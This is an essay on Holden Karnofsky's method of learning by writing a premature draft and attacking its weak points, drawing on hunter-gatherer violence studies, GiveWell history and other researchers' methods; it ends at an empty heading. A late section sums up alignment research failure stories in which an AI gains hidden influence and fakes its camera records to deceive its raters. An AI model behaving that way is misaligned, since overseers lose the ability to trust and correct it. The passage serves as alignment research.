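# Attacking the weakest point of your own draft in Holden Karnofsky's "Learning by Writing"

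## How Karnofsky learns a subject by writing about it

Learning by writing is a method for forming an opinion on an unfamiliar subject. The writer writes down an answer after very little reading, defends it, looks for places where it might be wrong, investigates one of them and rewrites. Holden Karnofsky described the method in *Learning By Writing*, an essay published on his blog, Cold Takes, on 22 February 2022. He expects the early answers to fail. Each is a working hypothesis, an answer the writer defends for now but expects to replace.

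Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and later led Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on global health, pandemics and risks from AI. He joined the AI company Anthropic in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, on its page *Holden Karnofsky*, lists him as a member of Anthropic's technical staff who works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments.

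The essay is a sequel to *Minimal-trust investigations*, in which Karnofsky observes that nearly everything he believes rests on trusting other people. For example, he brushes his teeth twice a day but has never read a study about it. Occasionally he does what he calls a minimal-trust investigation, in which he suspends that trust and examines the case for and against a claim himself, until he can keep up with experts on the narrow topic he has studied. This takes far more work than reading both sides of a debate, and he thinks most people have never done it.

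His main example, from GiveWell's early years, is insecticide-treated bednets, which protect sleepers from malaria. The usual argument for the nets is based on randomized trials. Karnofsky read many of them and found that in some, staff had visited homes daily or weekly to check that people were using the nets, which modern charities don't do. The most recent trial had ended in 2001, and none had tested the long-lasting nets that charities now hand out. So GiveWell had to look separately at current net use, insecticide resistance and changes in the nets themselves. Some people said that malaria fell wherever nets arrived, but in at least one case their "data" were estimates from a model that assumed nets reduce malaria. The usual argument for bednets held up fairly well, and he counts this investigation among those that taught him least.

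*Learning By Writing* is his account of how to get such an investigation started on a topic one knows nothing about.

### The premature draft

Karnofsky divides the process into eight steps. Step 1 is to pick a topic. He looks for claims that would be important if true and that he has no concrete reason to reject. His running example is the claim that life has gotten gradually, consistently better over human history.

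In step 2, Karnofsky reads the one to three most prominent pieces that defend the claim, attack it or review the evidence, and chats with people who know more than he does. For the example, he read the relevant parts of two books by the psychologist Steven Pinker, *The Better Angels of Our Nature* and *Enlightenment Now*, then searched for critics' responses to them. Most of the responses he found were about how peaceful hunter-gatherers had been.

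Step 3 is unusual because Karnofsky writes down an opinion long before he feels qualified to have one. He states it boldly, defends it aggressively and tries to rebut the best counterarguments. In his first draft, he argued roughly that life has gotten better throughout history, and that the best data cover the last few hundred years because earlier people kept few records. He wrote that people who claim the oldest and murkiest times were better have no evidence, and that hunter-gatherers were in fact very violent, so the early period presumably fits the same trend. He also mentioned that apes' lives seem horrible, a point he never used again. He reports that a defense like this usually fails almost immediately, and that even so crude a paragraph took real effort to write.

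Karnofsky writes down his claim early. He thinks many people try to review both sides of every point first, and he objects that this reading never ends. "Has life gotten better?" breaks down into questions about one measure of life over one period. Ten measures and five periods would make fifty disputes, and a conscientious reader could spend years on charts of the last two centuries alone. Once he had written his claim down, Karnofsky could see that he didn't need to. His draft relied on so many charts for the recent past that a flaw in any one of them would hardly matter, but for the hundreds of thousands of years before farming it relied on a skim of the evidence.

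Karnofsky also credits early writing with helping him remember. If he always has a hypothesis, each thing he reads either bears on it or doesn't. He calls this probably the biggest difference between reading a ton while retaining little and building up views whose reasoning he can still recall. He presents this as his own experience ("in my experience at least"). He wrote the account afterwards, and he has no comparison with someone who spent the same hours on the same question but read first.

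### Attacking it

The writer attacks the draft in two steps, listing its weaknesses in step 4 and deciding in step 5 which of them deserves more reading. A person could be good at one step and poor at the other, and a long list of sound objections is of little use to a writer who then spends a month on the least important one.

For step 4, Karnofsky gives two ways to play devil's advocate against himself. One is to look for people who contradict the working hypothesis and pick out their strongest points. The other is to go through the draft and mark as a weak point every claim for which he could honestly say that he hasn't looked at the arguments on both sides and might change his mind if he did. A beginner can use the second technique because it requires knowing only that a claim is unchecked, not what is wrong with it. Karnofsky adds that people with more knowledge of an area, or more practice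 at investigations, can be much better at noticing weak points.

In the example he listed three:

- All his charts came from books that might be biased. Other charts, which those books left out, might show the opposite.
- The claim that hunter-gatherers were violent looked right, and its critics looked hand-wavy and short of data, but he had only skimmed them. He ought to read them properly and extract their best arguments.
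- Even if hunter-gatherers were violent, the rest of their lives might have been good. Wikipedia painted a rosy picture.

In step 5, Karnofsky turns one of these weaknesses into a subquestion, a narrower question to investigate next. He chooses the reading most likely to change his big claim. He rarely reads a book from start to finish. He skips around for passages that might give him a solid reason to change his mind, reads those several times, and then works out what else he needs in order to understand them. He could spend a lifetime on any subquestion, so he keeps asking himself whether the point is a key one. Sometimes he can restate the claim so that it no longer depends on a disputed point, a skill he later named hypothesis rearticulation.

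Step 6 is to revise the claim or switch sides. Karnofsky tries to stop reading as soon as his view has shifted and write down the new version, even if it is still simplified and probably wrong. Often he goes further and argues the opposite side without being convinced of it. He says he learns more from noticing how he feels about the best arguments for each side than from trying to be even-handed from the start.

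So he reversed the example. In the new draft, he argued that progress had occurred only in the last few hundred years. Hunter-gatherers, on this view, had gotten important things right that we still haven't caught up with, including gender relations and mental health. Agriculture destroyed all that, humanity has been recovering ever since, and studying how hunter-gatherers lived is more promising than advancing science and technology. Karnofsky now thinks both drafts are wrong, but the reversal changed what he read, because he was trying to make the best case he could that life was better before farming. He had little reason to make that case well while he was defending the first draft.

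Step 7 is to repeat steps 3 to 6 many times. Karnofsky would feel ready to write, start, become dissatisfied with some point and go back to reading. He changed his headline several times on both violence and gender relations. He returned to the larger question, and to his worry about whether the charts were representative, only after he was satisfied about hunter-gatherers.

Step 8 brings in other people, and it comes late, once he can no longer easily tear the draft apart himself. Acquaintances come first, then experts and the public. They do much the same job as he did in step 4, and he publishes in that spirit: he can't easily find more problems, so others should try. They do find some. In *Pre-agriculture gender relations seem bad*, one of the two finished pieces from this investigation, he had complained that Wikipedia cited a whole book without saying which part. A reader pointed out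 that it did give a page number, and he corrected the post. (The page was in the index.)

Karnofsky says none of this is pleasant. He can't predict when a project will end, he often realizes after studying a topic in depth that he didn't need most of the time he spent, and about half the time he ends up agreeing with the conventional wisdom. He closes the essay by asking readers who try the method to tell him how it went.

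### What happened to the hunter-gatherers

The gender piece began with Karnofsky's doubts about Wikipedia's rosy picture of equality between the sexes. He followed the four citations behind it. One, attached to a sentence about African hunter-gatherers, led to a study of ancient burials in the Americas, and another led to a newspaper article mostly about the same study. A third led to a book chapter that quotes an anthropologist saying a Mbuti woman is in no way a man's social inferior, but the chapter also quotes the same anthropologist reporting that the Mbuti consider "a certain amount of wife-beating" good. The most systematic source he could find was a 1986 paper that scores 33 foraging societies on 13 properties. In 25 of them women apparently had no possibility of becoming leaders, and in 19 they had little or no voice in the affairs of the band. Gender relations had been a main argument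 for his reversed draft, and that argument no longer held, though he calls the evidence far from conclusive.

Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *Unraveling the evidence about violence among very early humans* came from reading Pinker's critics, whom he had first found hand-wavy. Their best argument was about sampling. Pinker had compared societies with and without a state, but many of his stateless societies were farmers or settled villagers, and many anthropologists think people lived in small nomadic bands for most of human history. The anthropologist Richard Lee objected that only 5 of Pinker's 27 stateless cases even remotely qualified as nomadic foragers.

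Karnofsky went through the 30 societies for which the website Our World in Data lists rates of violent death and tried to pick out the nomadic foragers. He could identify three.

| Population | Violent deaths per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|
| Median of all 30 societies | 420 |
| Murngin (northern Australia) | 330 |
| Tiwi (northern Australia) | 160 |
| !Kung, or Ju/'hoansi (Kalahari) | 42 |
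| World today, high estimate | 35.4 |
| World today, low estimate | 7.4 |

The median of the three is 160, well under half the median of the full set. The low estimate for today covers interpersonal violence, armed conflict and terrorism. The high estimate adds executions, poisonings, self-harm and road injuries, because nobody could tell Karnofsky exactly what the older figures included.

Karnofsky concluded with low confidence that violent death probably became more common as people settled down, around or before 10,000 BCE. He concluded with moderate confidence that today's world is less violent than either the nomadic or the settled societies of prehistory. The early rise in violence, if real, would mean that life did not improve steadily, contrary to the first draft. Today's lower violence would also make the reversed draft somewhat less appealing.

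Three societies is a very small sample, and Karnofsky acknowledged that the numbers were poor. The Tiwi figure comes from a remark that at least sixteen men aged 25 to 45 died in feuds in the decade from 1893 to 1903. He could not tell how anyone had turned that into a yearly rate for the whole population, or whether somebody had written about that decade because it was unusually bloody. The other two figures came from out-of-print books he could not find. He also estimated that twentieth-century atrocities, averaged over the century, killed about 81 per 100,000 people a year, nearly double the !Kung rate.

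He found trouble in a source table as well. A 2009 paper by the economist Samuel Bowles, one of the main sources for Pinker's forager figures, sorts eight societies into nomadic and settled, and Karnofsky counted what seemed to be four meaningful errors in its eight rows. The Cold Takes supplement to *Has Life Gotten Better?* goes through them:

- **Ache:** Bowles put 30% of deaths down to violence between people, but the killers were modern outsiders.
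- **Hiwi:** The 17% in the table mixed killings by outsiders with killings among the Hiwi, and the corrected figure is 7.2%.
- **Tiwi:** Bowles labels them settled. Karnofsky believes they were nomadic.
- **Casiguran Agta:** Bowles counted ten killings where the source reports nine.

Two of the errors are serious, but the Agta slip barely changes the figure and the Tiwi label is a matter of judgment, so "four of eight" makes the problem sound slightly worse than it is. The anthropologist Douglas Fry had caught the Ache and Hiwi problems before Karnofsky did, and Our World in Data had caught the Agta one. The Tiwi row matters most for Karnofsky's result, because he overruled Bowles there while accepting Bowles's word that the Murngin were nomadic. Without the Tiwi, his median would be 186, midway between the figures for the two remaining societies and still far below 420.

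### A larger study of the same question

John Halstead and Philip Thomson later studied the same question with much more data, and summarize their results in *The prehistoric psychopath*, in Works in Progress. They used about 150 archaeological sites of prehistoric hunter-gatherers, compared with 21 in Pinker's source, and estimated that about 100 in every 100,000 people died violently each year. They convert Pinker's own figure, at least 14% of deaths, into at least 420 per 100,000. Karnofsky also has a figure of 420, but his is the median of thirty recorded rates, so the match isn't evidence that the number is right. For the world between 2004 and 2021, Halstead and Thomson give about 8 per 100,000, close to Karnofsky's low estimate. They also find that early farmers were considerably more violent than the hunter-gatherers they replaced.

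The larger study's findings match his view of the direction of both changes. His low-confidence guess that violence rose looks more likely to be right than he had thought, and the rise may have been bigger. He had guessed that settled populations were roughly twice as violent as nomadic ones. In the full report, *How violent was the pre-agricultural world?*, Thomson and Halstead put the median for small farming societies at 595, 4.8 times their median for foragers, though farmers and settled people are not quite the same group.

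The agreement is only partly independent. Thomson and Halstead thank Karnofsky for commenting, answering queries and sharing materials, and they cite him on the Ache and the Hiwi. Their sample of eight living or recently observed forager societies has a median of 124 and includes Karnofsky's three, the Murngin, the Tiwi and the !Kung. They took their societies from an anthropologist's list of suitable foragers, which gives some outside support to Karnofsky's choice. But a larger sample can't correct a bad figure that both studies use. The anthropologist who compiled the Murngin data counted 100 deaths in warfare over twenty years, then doubled the number because he felt sure he had missed some.

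The skeletons are a separate source of evidence, with its own problems. About half of the 13,732 in the data set come from California, and only 154 are more than 14,000 years old. Many killings leave no mark on bone, so Thomson and Halstead adjusted the raw counts upward, using a method they say involved "a good deal of guesswork". They call the data in both fields "unusually shaky". Pinker, whose estimates they reject as much too high, reviewed the report. He disagrees with some of its conclusions but expects it to become the standard reference. According to the web edition, *Violence Before Agriculture*, they did the research for *What We Owe the Future*, a book by the philosopher William MacAskill.

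When Karnofsky attacked his own draft, he did not fully test the skeletal evidence. He sensibly gave archaeology less weight than anthropologists' observations, because it is hard to know whether a wound was deliberate or fatal, or whether a burial ground was reserved for the war dead. He read a critic, R. Brian Ferguson, who argued that about a third of Pinker's 21 sites should be dropped and that the rest were unusually violent. Karnofsky spot-checked some of the more peaceful sites that Ferguson offered in reply, but he did not examine the claim about the third to be dropped, because it didn't seem likely to change the overall picture. He guessed that the high-violence reading of the archaeology was closest to the truth. Works in Progress reports a rate about a quarter of Pinker's once the farming sites are removed and many more sites are added. Karnofsky's main conclusions survived because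 they had never depended on the skeletons, but the critics had a better case on the archaeology than he recognized.

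## Which weak point to investigate, and when to change the claim instead

Karnofsky mostly left the dispute over the skeletons alone because he didn't expect it to change the larger picture. By that test, the next claim to investigate is often one he doubts less than others. For instance, he never resolved whether apes really live horrible lives. Bonobos' reputation for peacefulness complicates the question, but no answer would have told him much about human history.

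### Two weak points in one argument

In 2021 Karnofsky ranked two weak points in his own published work. His "most important century" series argues that this century could be the most important in human history, because people may well develop AI that automates scientific and technological progress, and the resulting explosion of progress would make the world radically unfamiliar.

Karnofsky's *Weak point in "most important century": full automation* covers the point he considered weakest. The series assumes that AI can do everything that scientific progress requires, but perhaps it could do only 99%. AI systems might be able to propose experiments but not run them, or might need regulators' permission first. The last 1% could hold up everything else, and growth would be far lower. Karnofsky had cited surveys of experts, but the respondents may have been picturing something slightly less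 capable than the survey's wording implied. Even an AI that could do everything people do might have to wait for slow experiments to finish.

He accepts nearly all of this. He replies that automation has to be extreme but doesn't have to cover the whole economy. It might be enough for AI systems to develop better and better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes. He admits that he hasn't shown this convincingly or "poked as hard" as he could.

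The other post, Karnofsky's *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, is about the idea that advanced AI could make societies stable for billions of years, with the same rulers or ideology throughout. He ranks lock-in second, behind full automation, because his conclusion depends on it less. If he ranked weak points by how doubtful they are, lock-in would be a strong candidate for first place, since it is a claim about billions of years that the series supported with a section he calls "pretty hand-wavy" and a link to a physicist's informal notes. But even without lock-in, this century would still be humanity's last chance to shape the transition to a world run by something very unlike humans, which is one of his two definitions of "most important". If full automation is removed instead, it becomes doubtful that AI would change the world very quickly or very much.

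Karnofsky did defend part of his argument about lock-in. He lists what stopped past rulers from freezing their societies, such as death, generational turnover and weak control over people's behavior, and argues that technology could remove most of these obstacles. Competition between societies looks harder to remove, as a critic on the blog Overcoming Bias had pointed out. So he also makes a more modest claim, that this century might determine whether the future is locked in, ruled by predictable competition or truly open, and that this alone would make the century unusually important. The critic's point is a much weaker objection to this claim.

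Karnofsky published both weaknesses unresolved, and other people worked on them. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson asked whether human-level AI would arrive suddenly or whether nearly as capable systems would exist many years earlier. He estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Jess Riedel, the physicist whose notes Karnofsky had linked to, later wrote a longer report on lock-in with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman.

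Automation of research is very uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much its coding agents speed up its own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs and serves models. Researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better agents may explain only part of the rise.

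Judgment seems to lag behind execution. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers still complain about the agents' research judgment, though they also say an agent helped produce key insights for their newest model. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) identifies open-ended research as an unresolved bottleneck but doesn't settle whether self-improving AI would need it. So the weak point Karnofsky ranked first is still unresolved five years later. Success rates are rising fast, but the slowest tasks could still hold up the rest in the way he described.

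### Investigate, reword or write it down

A writer who finds an important weak point can investigate it, change the claim so that it no longer depends on that point, or record the question and move on.

In *The Wicked Problem Experience*, Karnofsky explains why this choice is so hard. He calls a problem wicked when it is vaguely defined and has no clear goal or end point, as with "Which charity should I donate to?" The writer keeps changing his mind about what he is trying to show. When a claim stops looking right, he needs a new one that is coherent, important if true and possible to argue for. This is hypothesis rearticulation, and most candidates fail. Some are "too strong" and would take too much work to examine properly. Others are "too weak" to be worth anyone's time.

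Karnofsky rearticulated his claim in the project on whether life has gotten better. As he recounts in *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*, he called the period between the years 0 and 1000 a "mystery" and argued only that nobody should be confident in the tempting stories about it, rather than wearing himself out trying to establish how quality of life changed in each part of the world.

GiveWell often recorded a question instead of investigating it right away. Its reports used to end with a long section called "Questions for further investigation", which included questions such as whether governments spend less on bednets when charities pay for them. Karnofsky would ask a colleague whether they would rather spend another 100 hours on a question like this or write a few sentences giving their best guess and move on. Sometimes they chose the 100 hours, and he thinks GiveWell eventually got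 to nearly all of the questions over the years. A best guess is better than a blank marked "to do", because a writer who returns to the blank may find that they can't argue the point when other parts of the draft already depend on it.

There is no formula for choosing among these options. Karnofsky sometimes tries to get around a debate, then finds he can't reach a reasonable conclusion without studying it in exhausting depth.

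### Forty-eight websites

Karnofsky's longest example of choosing wrongly comes from 2007. He and his GiveWell co-founder, Elie Hassenfeld, had invited charities to apply for $25,000 grants and had picked a winner, Population Services International. Karnofsky then started writing a page to explain what their recommendations did and didn't mean.

Karnofsky began by writing that GiveWell looked for the single charity that saves the most lives per dollar. But it plainly hadn't found that charity. For one thing, he had no idea how to compare the applicants with cancer research, and GiveWell had written that it was less confident in the winner than in two of the other applicants. So he wrote a completely candid version, in which he said that GiveWell had arbitrarily chosen to focus on saving lives in Africa, emailed 107 organizations, heard back from 59, picked 12 finalists and then made a largely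 aesthetic judgment. He couldn't see why anyone would want to read that version.

Karnofsky's third version was that the top charities were the ones with "verifiable, demonstrated" impact. He liked it, but it implied that the 48 charities that had ignored GiveWell's emails had no such evidence, so he decided to check. He got through six websites in the first hour, found nothing, and expected the whole job to take eight hours. Then he came to a water charity that had a map of its wells and cited research on whether wells save lives, which he started reading. Two weeks later he had covered only ten more charities. He gave himself one more week to finish and got 60% of the way through the list.

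Karnofsky concludes that he was doing extra work to establish points he "ultimately just needed to sidestep". He reconstructed the story from memory long afterwards and warns that it probably isn't literally accurate, so the numbers are only a rough guide to scale.

The verdict seems right, though a stricter reader could object that one of the 48 might have had excellent evidence on its website and deserved the recommendation. Donors would have wanted to know that. Eight hours was a reasonable amount of time to spend finding out, but the work grew to several weeks, and GiveWell could simply have told donors that it had compared only the charities that applied. Karnofsky's mistake was mostly that he kept going once the work was taking so much longer. He now advises writers to keep re-estimating when they will finish at their actual pace, and to interrupt themselves often enough to notice when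 the estimate changes. Hassenfeld did some of this for him in GiveWell's early days. Karnofsky thinks he ended up about three times as thorough as Hassenfeld wanted and a third as thorough as he had originally planned.

One reader suggested to Karnofsky, without really endorsing the objection, that finding good global health charities isn't a wicked problem. A person could skim the existing research, apply some quick heuristics and look for charities that run the best programs. The reader said that Giving What We Can had identified the Against Malaria Foundation, a bednet charity, through a faster process, and that the philosopher Peter Singer's recommendations didn't seem much worse than GiveWell's.

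Karnofsky disputed the history. He believed that Giving What We Can had taken the bednet recommendation from GiveWell, and that Singer generally hadn't recommended GiveWell's top charities before GiveWell did. He granted that a much quicker approach often gets a researcher part of the way, and that Giving What We Can had probably found another good charity, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, first. He thought the slow approach becomes more valuable as the stakes rise, because more money depends on the details and because charities could learn to game a quick heuristic. That is a good defense of GiveWell's research in general, but it doesn't justify the weeks he spent on the websites, which he himself regards as misdirected.

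### When to stop

A writer who can't settle every point needs some way to tell when the draft is good enough. Karnofsky rejects the standard that every claim should have rigorous, conclusive support ("that way madness lies"). He asks how hard it would be for a critic to show that the conclusion is significantly off in a particular direction, or far less robust than the writer has claimed. He measures this in hours, for different critics:

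- **A-hardness** is the minimum number of hours that anyone in the world would need.
- **B-hardness** is the minimum for anyone who isn't very hard to get hold of, including people who know the topic well.
- **C-hardness** is the minimum for a reasonably smart critic who isn't well informed and looks for flaws alone.

Karnofsky recalls that GiveWell kept donors much better once its staff could answer an hour of questions, showing each time that they had thought harder about the point than the donor had and would need perhaps 10 to 100 hours to improve their answer. He puts GiveWell's C-hardness at that stage at about 10 hours or more, and guesses that its A-hardness later passed 100. These are rough recollections. Still, the test gives the writer a reason to leave some weak points alone, since a flaw that wouldn't help a critic overturn the conclusion doesn't lower the conclusion's hardness.

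The test has a loophole, because a writer can raise the hardness of a draft by making it vaguer. No critic, given any number of hours, could show that the claim that hunter-gatherers' lives were good in some ways and bad in others is "significantly off". Karnofsky's requirement that the new claim be important if true guards against this, but the writer decides what counts as important. It helps to tell readers what the argument has lost, as he did when he described his series without lock-in. If the rest of the draft still relies on the stronger claim, the writer has only hidden the problem.

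Karnofsky wrote these tips for people who tend to research too much, and he says he would give the average person very different ones. He thinks the vast majority of people who "investigate" important questions write down a belief, cite some evidence they haven't looked at carefully and publish. He wants the writer to study the strongest parts of both sides before skipping any steps.

### An illustrative rule for what to check first

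Karnofsky doesn't turn his test into a formula. The rule here is not his, but it illustrates how doubt, importance and effort trade off.

Suppose a claim in the draft has probability q of being wrong, and an error in it has probability r of overturning the main conclusion. Checking the claim takes c hours. The writer should check claims in decreasing order of qr/c, the chance of overturning the conclusion per hour of work.

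The rule assumes that the claims are independent, that each check takes its full c hours and gives a definite answer, and that the writer stops at the first failure that overturns the conclusion, because at that point he has a new draft to write. Take three claims for which r = 1, so that any failure is fatal:

| Claim | Chance it is wrong (q) | Hours to check (c) | qr/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 40 | 0.0125 |
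| B | 0.3 | 6 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The rule puts C first, then B, then A. The writer always checks C, which takes an hour. He has a 0.9 chance of needing to check B, because C survived, and a 0.9 × 0.7 chance of needing to check A, because both survived. The expected time is 1 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 40 = 31.6 hours. If he starts with the most doubtful claim and works down, it is 40 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 43.35 hours. Both orders have a 68.5% chance of overturning the conclusion, but the first gives him a 37% chance of finding a fatal flaw within seven hours.

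Comparing two neighboring claims in the order shows why the rule works. With p = qr, checking claim 1 first takes c₁ + (1 − p₁)c₂ on average, and checking claim 2 first takes c₂ + (1 − p₂)c₁. The first time is shorter exactly when p₁/c₁ is larger than p₂/c₂, so any order that breaks the rule contains a neighboring pair that the writer could swap to save time.

Changing r can matter as much as changing q. If a failure of B would overturn the conclusion only one time in ten, B's score drops to 0.005 and it falls behind A, even though B is just as doubtful and takes no longer to check. Bad estimates of c can also distort the ranking. If C turned out to take 20 hours, it would rank last, and Karnofsky's eight-hour check of charity websites shows how easily a check can become a long job.

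In *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018), Jacob Steinhardt reached nearly the same rule by thinking about projects in machine learning and mathematics in which every part has to succeed. He recommends starting with the work that yields the most information per unit of time. He used to do the easy parts first, then hit an obstacle in the hard part that forced him to scrap the whole plan. Starting with the hardest part isn't quite right either, because a hard part may be slow but fairly safe.

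Steinhardt gives two ways to calculate which task to do first. In one example, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, while a hard one takes four hours and has a 40% chance. Doing the easy task first saves 24 minutes on average, because there is a 10% chance of skipping 240 minutes of work. Doing the hard task first saves 18, because there is a 60% chance of skipping 30. This is the same comparison as qr/c with r = 1. The swapping argument shows that sorting by this ratio is enough even with many tasks, though Steinhardt thought one would have to compare every possible order, which would make the method unworkable. His other method assumes that a failure can appear at any moment during a task, and it narrowly favors doing the hard task first. That assumption may suit reading better, since a damaging passage can turn up in the first ten minutes, especially for someone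 who skips around looking for it.

Steinhardt also suggests gathering a little easily obtained information about every part before finishing any of them, such as by looking through a few thousand items before processing an enormous dataset. For a writer, this would mean spending an hour on each weak point before spending a week on any one. He reports that he went from little progress in over a year to a project every four months, though other changes contributed.

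### Chains and clusters

Steinhardt's projects fail if any part fails, so for him r is always 1. Most drafts don't fail whenever one part does. *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Karnofsky's post for GiveWell, helps explain when one bad claim is fatal. Sequence thinking has the form "A, and B, and C, therefore X". Cluster thinking means looking at a decision from several perspectives, noting what each implies, and weighing them by how much confidence each deserves.

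One wrong step can ruin an argument that needs every step to hold. Karnofsky's example is the economist Robin Hanson's case for signing up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. It rests on ten propositions, and Hanson gave each a probability between 50% and 80%. If all ten were 80% likely, the argument would have about an 11% chance of holding. If the probability of one were really one in 100,000, that chance would fall by a factor of 80,000. A condition that Hanson forgot to list could lower it just as much.

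In cluster thinking, an uncertain argument can't have much influence, however extreme its conclusion. Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that researches how to make space colonization more likely. His sequence thinker cuts his estimate of the space charity's value by 95%, then 75%, then 80%, then 95% again, a factor of 8,000 in all, and still prefers it because the possible benefit is so vast. The cluster thinker gives that calculation a little weight but chooses the vaccines because they look good from several perspectives he trusts more, so an error in the calculation wouldn't change his choice.

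Karnofsky's charts of the last two centuries formed a cluster of this kind, so r was tiny for each chart. Most of the "most important century" argument, by contrast, depends on full automation.

Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking leads to better decisions, but he values sequence thinking for discussion and reflection because it makes assumptions visible. That suggests writing a draft as a chain of reasoning, so that its weak points show, and then asking how much of the conclusion other arguments would support if a link broke. Those arguments shouldn't share the same weakness. Biased selection in the books Karnofsky used would have undermined all his charts at once, so he was right to look for charts the books had left out.

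## What forecasters, rationalist writers and alignment researchers advise

Karnofsky was not the first to recommend answering early and then attacking the answer. A Silicon Valley forecaster had been doing it since the mid-1980s, and some AI safety researchers follow a similar routine. But a geologist argued against early answers in a lecture in 1889, and the best-known modern version of that argument comes from a writer who also thinks people should attack their own beliefs much harder than they do.

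### A sequence of lousy forecasts

Paul Saffo (2008), in *Strong Opinions weakly held*, advises forecasters to make a tentative forecast before they have finished looking for data. He forces himself to make one from whatever he knows, attacks it, and uses what he learns to decide what to look for next. The strong opinion is a conclusion he reaches by intuition, however imperfect. Holding it weakly means trying to prove it wrong by looking for information that doesn't fit or points in an entirely different direction. Saffo reports that a few rounds of this lead to a useful forecast surprisingly quickly.

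These are roughly Karnofsky's steps 3 to 6, with less detail. Saffo says that after the demolition, intuition will eventually supply a new hypothesis, but Karnofsky found rearticulating a hypothesis much harder than that. Saffo's post also gives no advice on which part of a forecast to attack first. Nova (2007), in *Paul Saffo's tools and hints about forecast*, quotes him warning against relying too much on a single piece of seemingly strong information because it supports a conclusion one has already reached. Saffo trusts a lot of interlocking weak information more, which is close to Karnofsky's preference for cluster thinking.

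Saffo (2008), in his talk *Embracing Uncertainty*, described the forecaster's job as mapping a "cone of uncertainty", the range of possible outcomes, which widens the further ahead one looks. A forecaster can do that well without choosing between two outcomes. Karnofsky, by contrast, wants a claim he can defend, so he has to choose. Many forecasts can also be checked against later events, but no future event will settle whether hunter-gatherers had good lives, so Karnofsky depends much more on his own attacks on his draft and on his readers.

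Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), a book about the most accurate participants in a large forecasting tournament, recommends treating beliefs as hypotheses to test. The best forecasters it describes also attach probabilities to their beliefs and revise them often, usually by a little. A forecaster who has written down 70% can move to 65% after reading a decent objection. Someone boldly defending a claim can't make a small concession as easily, and may keep defending the claim until it is clearly untenable.

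A writer at the business blog Commoncog gave up Saffo's rule after reading the book, and now suggests committing to an opinion along with explicit expectations that events could contradict. Karnofsky could have done this for his first draft by writing down, before he read Pinker's critics, what the records of nomadic bands should show if hunter-gatherers really were very violent. His eight steps don't include this, but adding it would take little effort.

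### Telling a story about how it fails

In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), applies a similar method to the unsolved problem of training AI without ever producing a system that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He alternates between proposing a training algorithm and telling a plausible story about how it fails.

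In one simple proposal, an AI learns to predict what its cameras will record after any action, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI picks plans that would get high ratings. In Christiano's failure story, the AI comes to understand the world better than the people rating it. It finds a plan that gains influence in ways they can't recognize, then uses that influence to make the cameras record a fiction that looks better than any real future. So he gives the raters AI assistants, which point out consequences they missed. In the next failure story, the AI's model of the world covers events off camera, such as what code a computer is running, and the assistants can't access that information.

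Christiano's next idea was to search only for models of the world that people can understand. In his failure story, an AI predicted everything by simulating atoms. This turned out to be impossible, because the computer would have had to simulate itself in full detail. But an AI that used merely unfamiliar concepts would cause the same trouble. Karnofsky's steps don't include a separate check on the objections, though in practice he did check some, such as the one based on Ferguson's peaceful burial sites.

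Christiano's standard is much harsher than Karnofsky's. He rules out an algorithm if he can tell one plausible story about how it fails, even if he has no idea whether that would ever happen, because he wants a method that works in the worst case. Karnofsky could tolerate a flaw in any one of his charts. The harsh standard speeds up the work, since it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it would behave in practice. ARC acknowledges that the standard may make it completely miss approaches that exploit the structure of realistic AI models. Christiano guessed that he had a 25–50% chance of finding an algorithm that meets this standard.

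Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked in the comments how Christiano decides a story is good enough to send him back to look for algorithms. Shah thought the off-camera objection was mostly a clearer version of one people had raised years before, about translating between two languages with the help of people who know only one of them. Christiano replied that his bar is low, and that he treats a story as plausible until something proves it implausible. He recalled that his optimism about the approach had perhaps peaked midway through writing a post about it, and that by the time he finished he basically had a story about how it could fail. Even so, until mid-2017 he thought something like it might work without too many big changes.

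Writing the post seems to have exposed a flaw in the approach, but Christiano kept pursuing it for some time afterward. He thought he could perhaps revise it to meet the objection, and repairing a promising idea is often right, so he wasn't necessarily acting out of attachment. But it would have been hard for anyone, including him, to tell at the time whether he was repairing a promising idea or was just attached to it.

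Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, worries about researchers who don't doubt their own results. Nanda (2025), in *My Research Process*, estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless for this reason. He can often see a simple, boring explanation that the authors never tested. He finds that resolving to be more skeptical doesn't help much, and that too little skepticism "just feels like doing research." He recommends concrete habits, such as asking another researcher for alternative explanations, choosing examples at random to avoid cherry-picking, and asking how to find out as quickly as possible if a project is doomed.

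Nanda doesn't much mind believing something false for a while, provided he moves fast and keeps trying to falsify it. He also thinks researchers can be too skeptical to explore a promising but unproven idea. Karnofsky treats his first drafts in much the same way. But Nanda tells researchers not to move on as soon as they have one plausible hypothesis, and to keep most of their probability on "something I haven't thought of yet". In *How I Think About My Research Process*, writing up is the last of four stages, after choosing a problem, exploring it and testing hypotheses. Nanda's field has quick experiments that can disprove a false belief early, whereas Karnofsky could often only read more.

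### The favorite child

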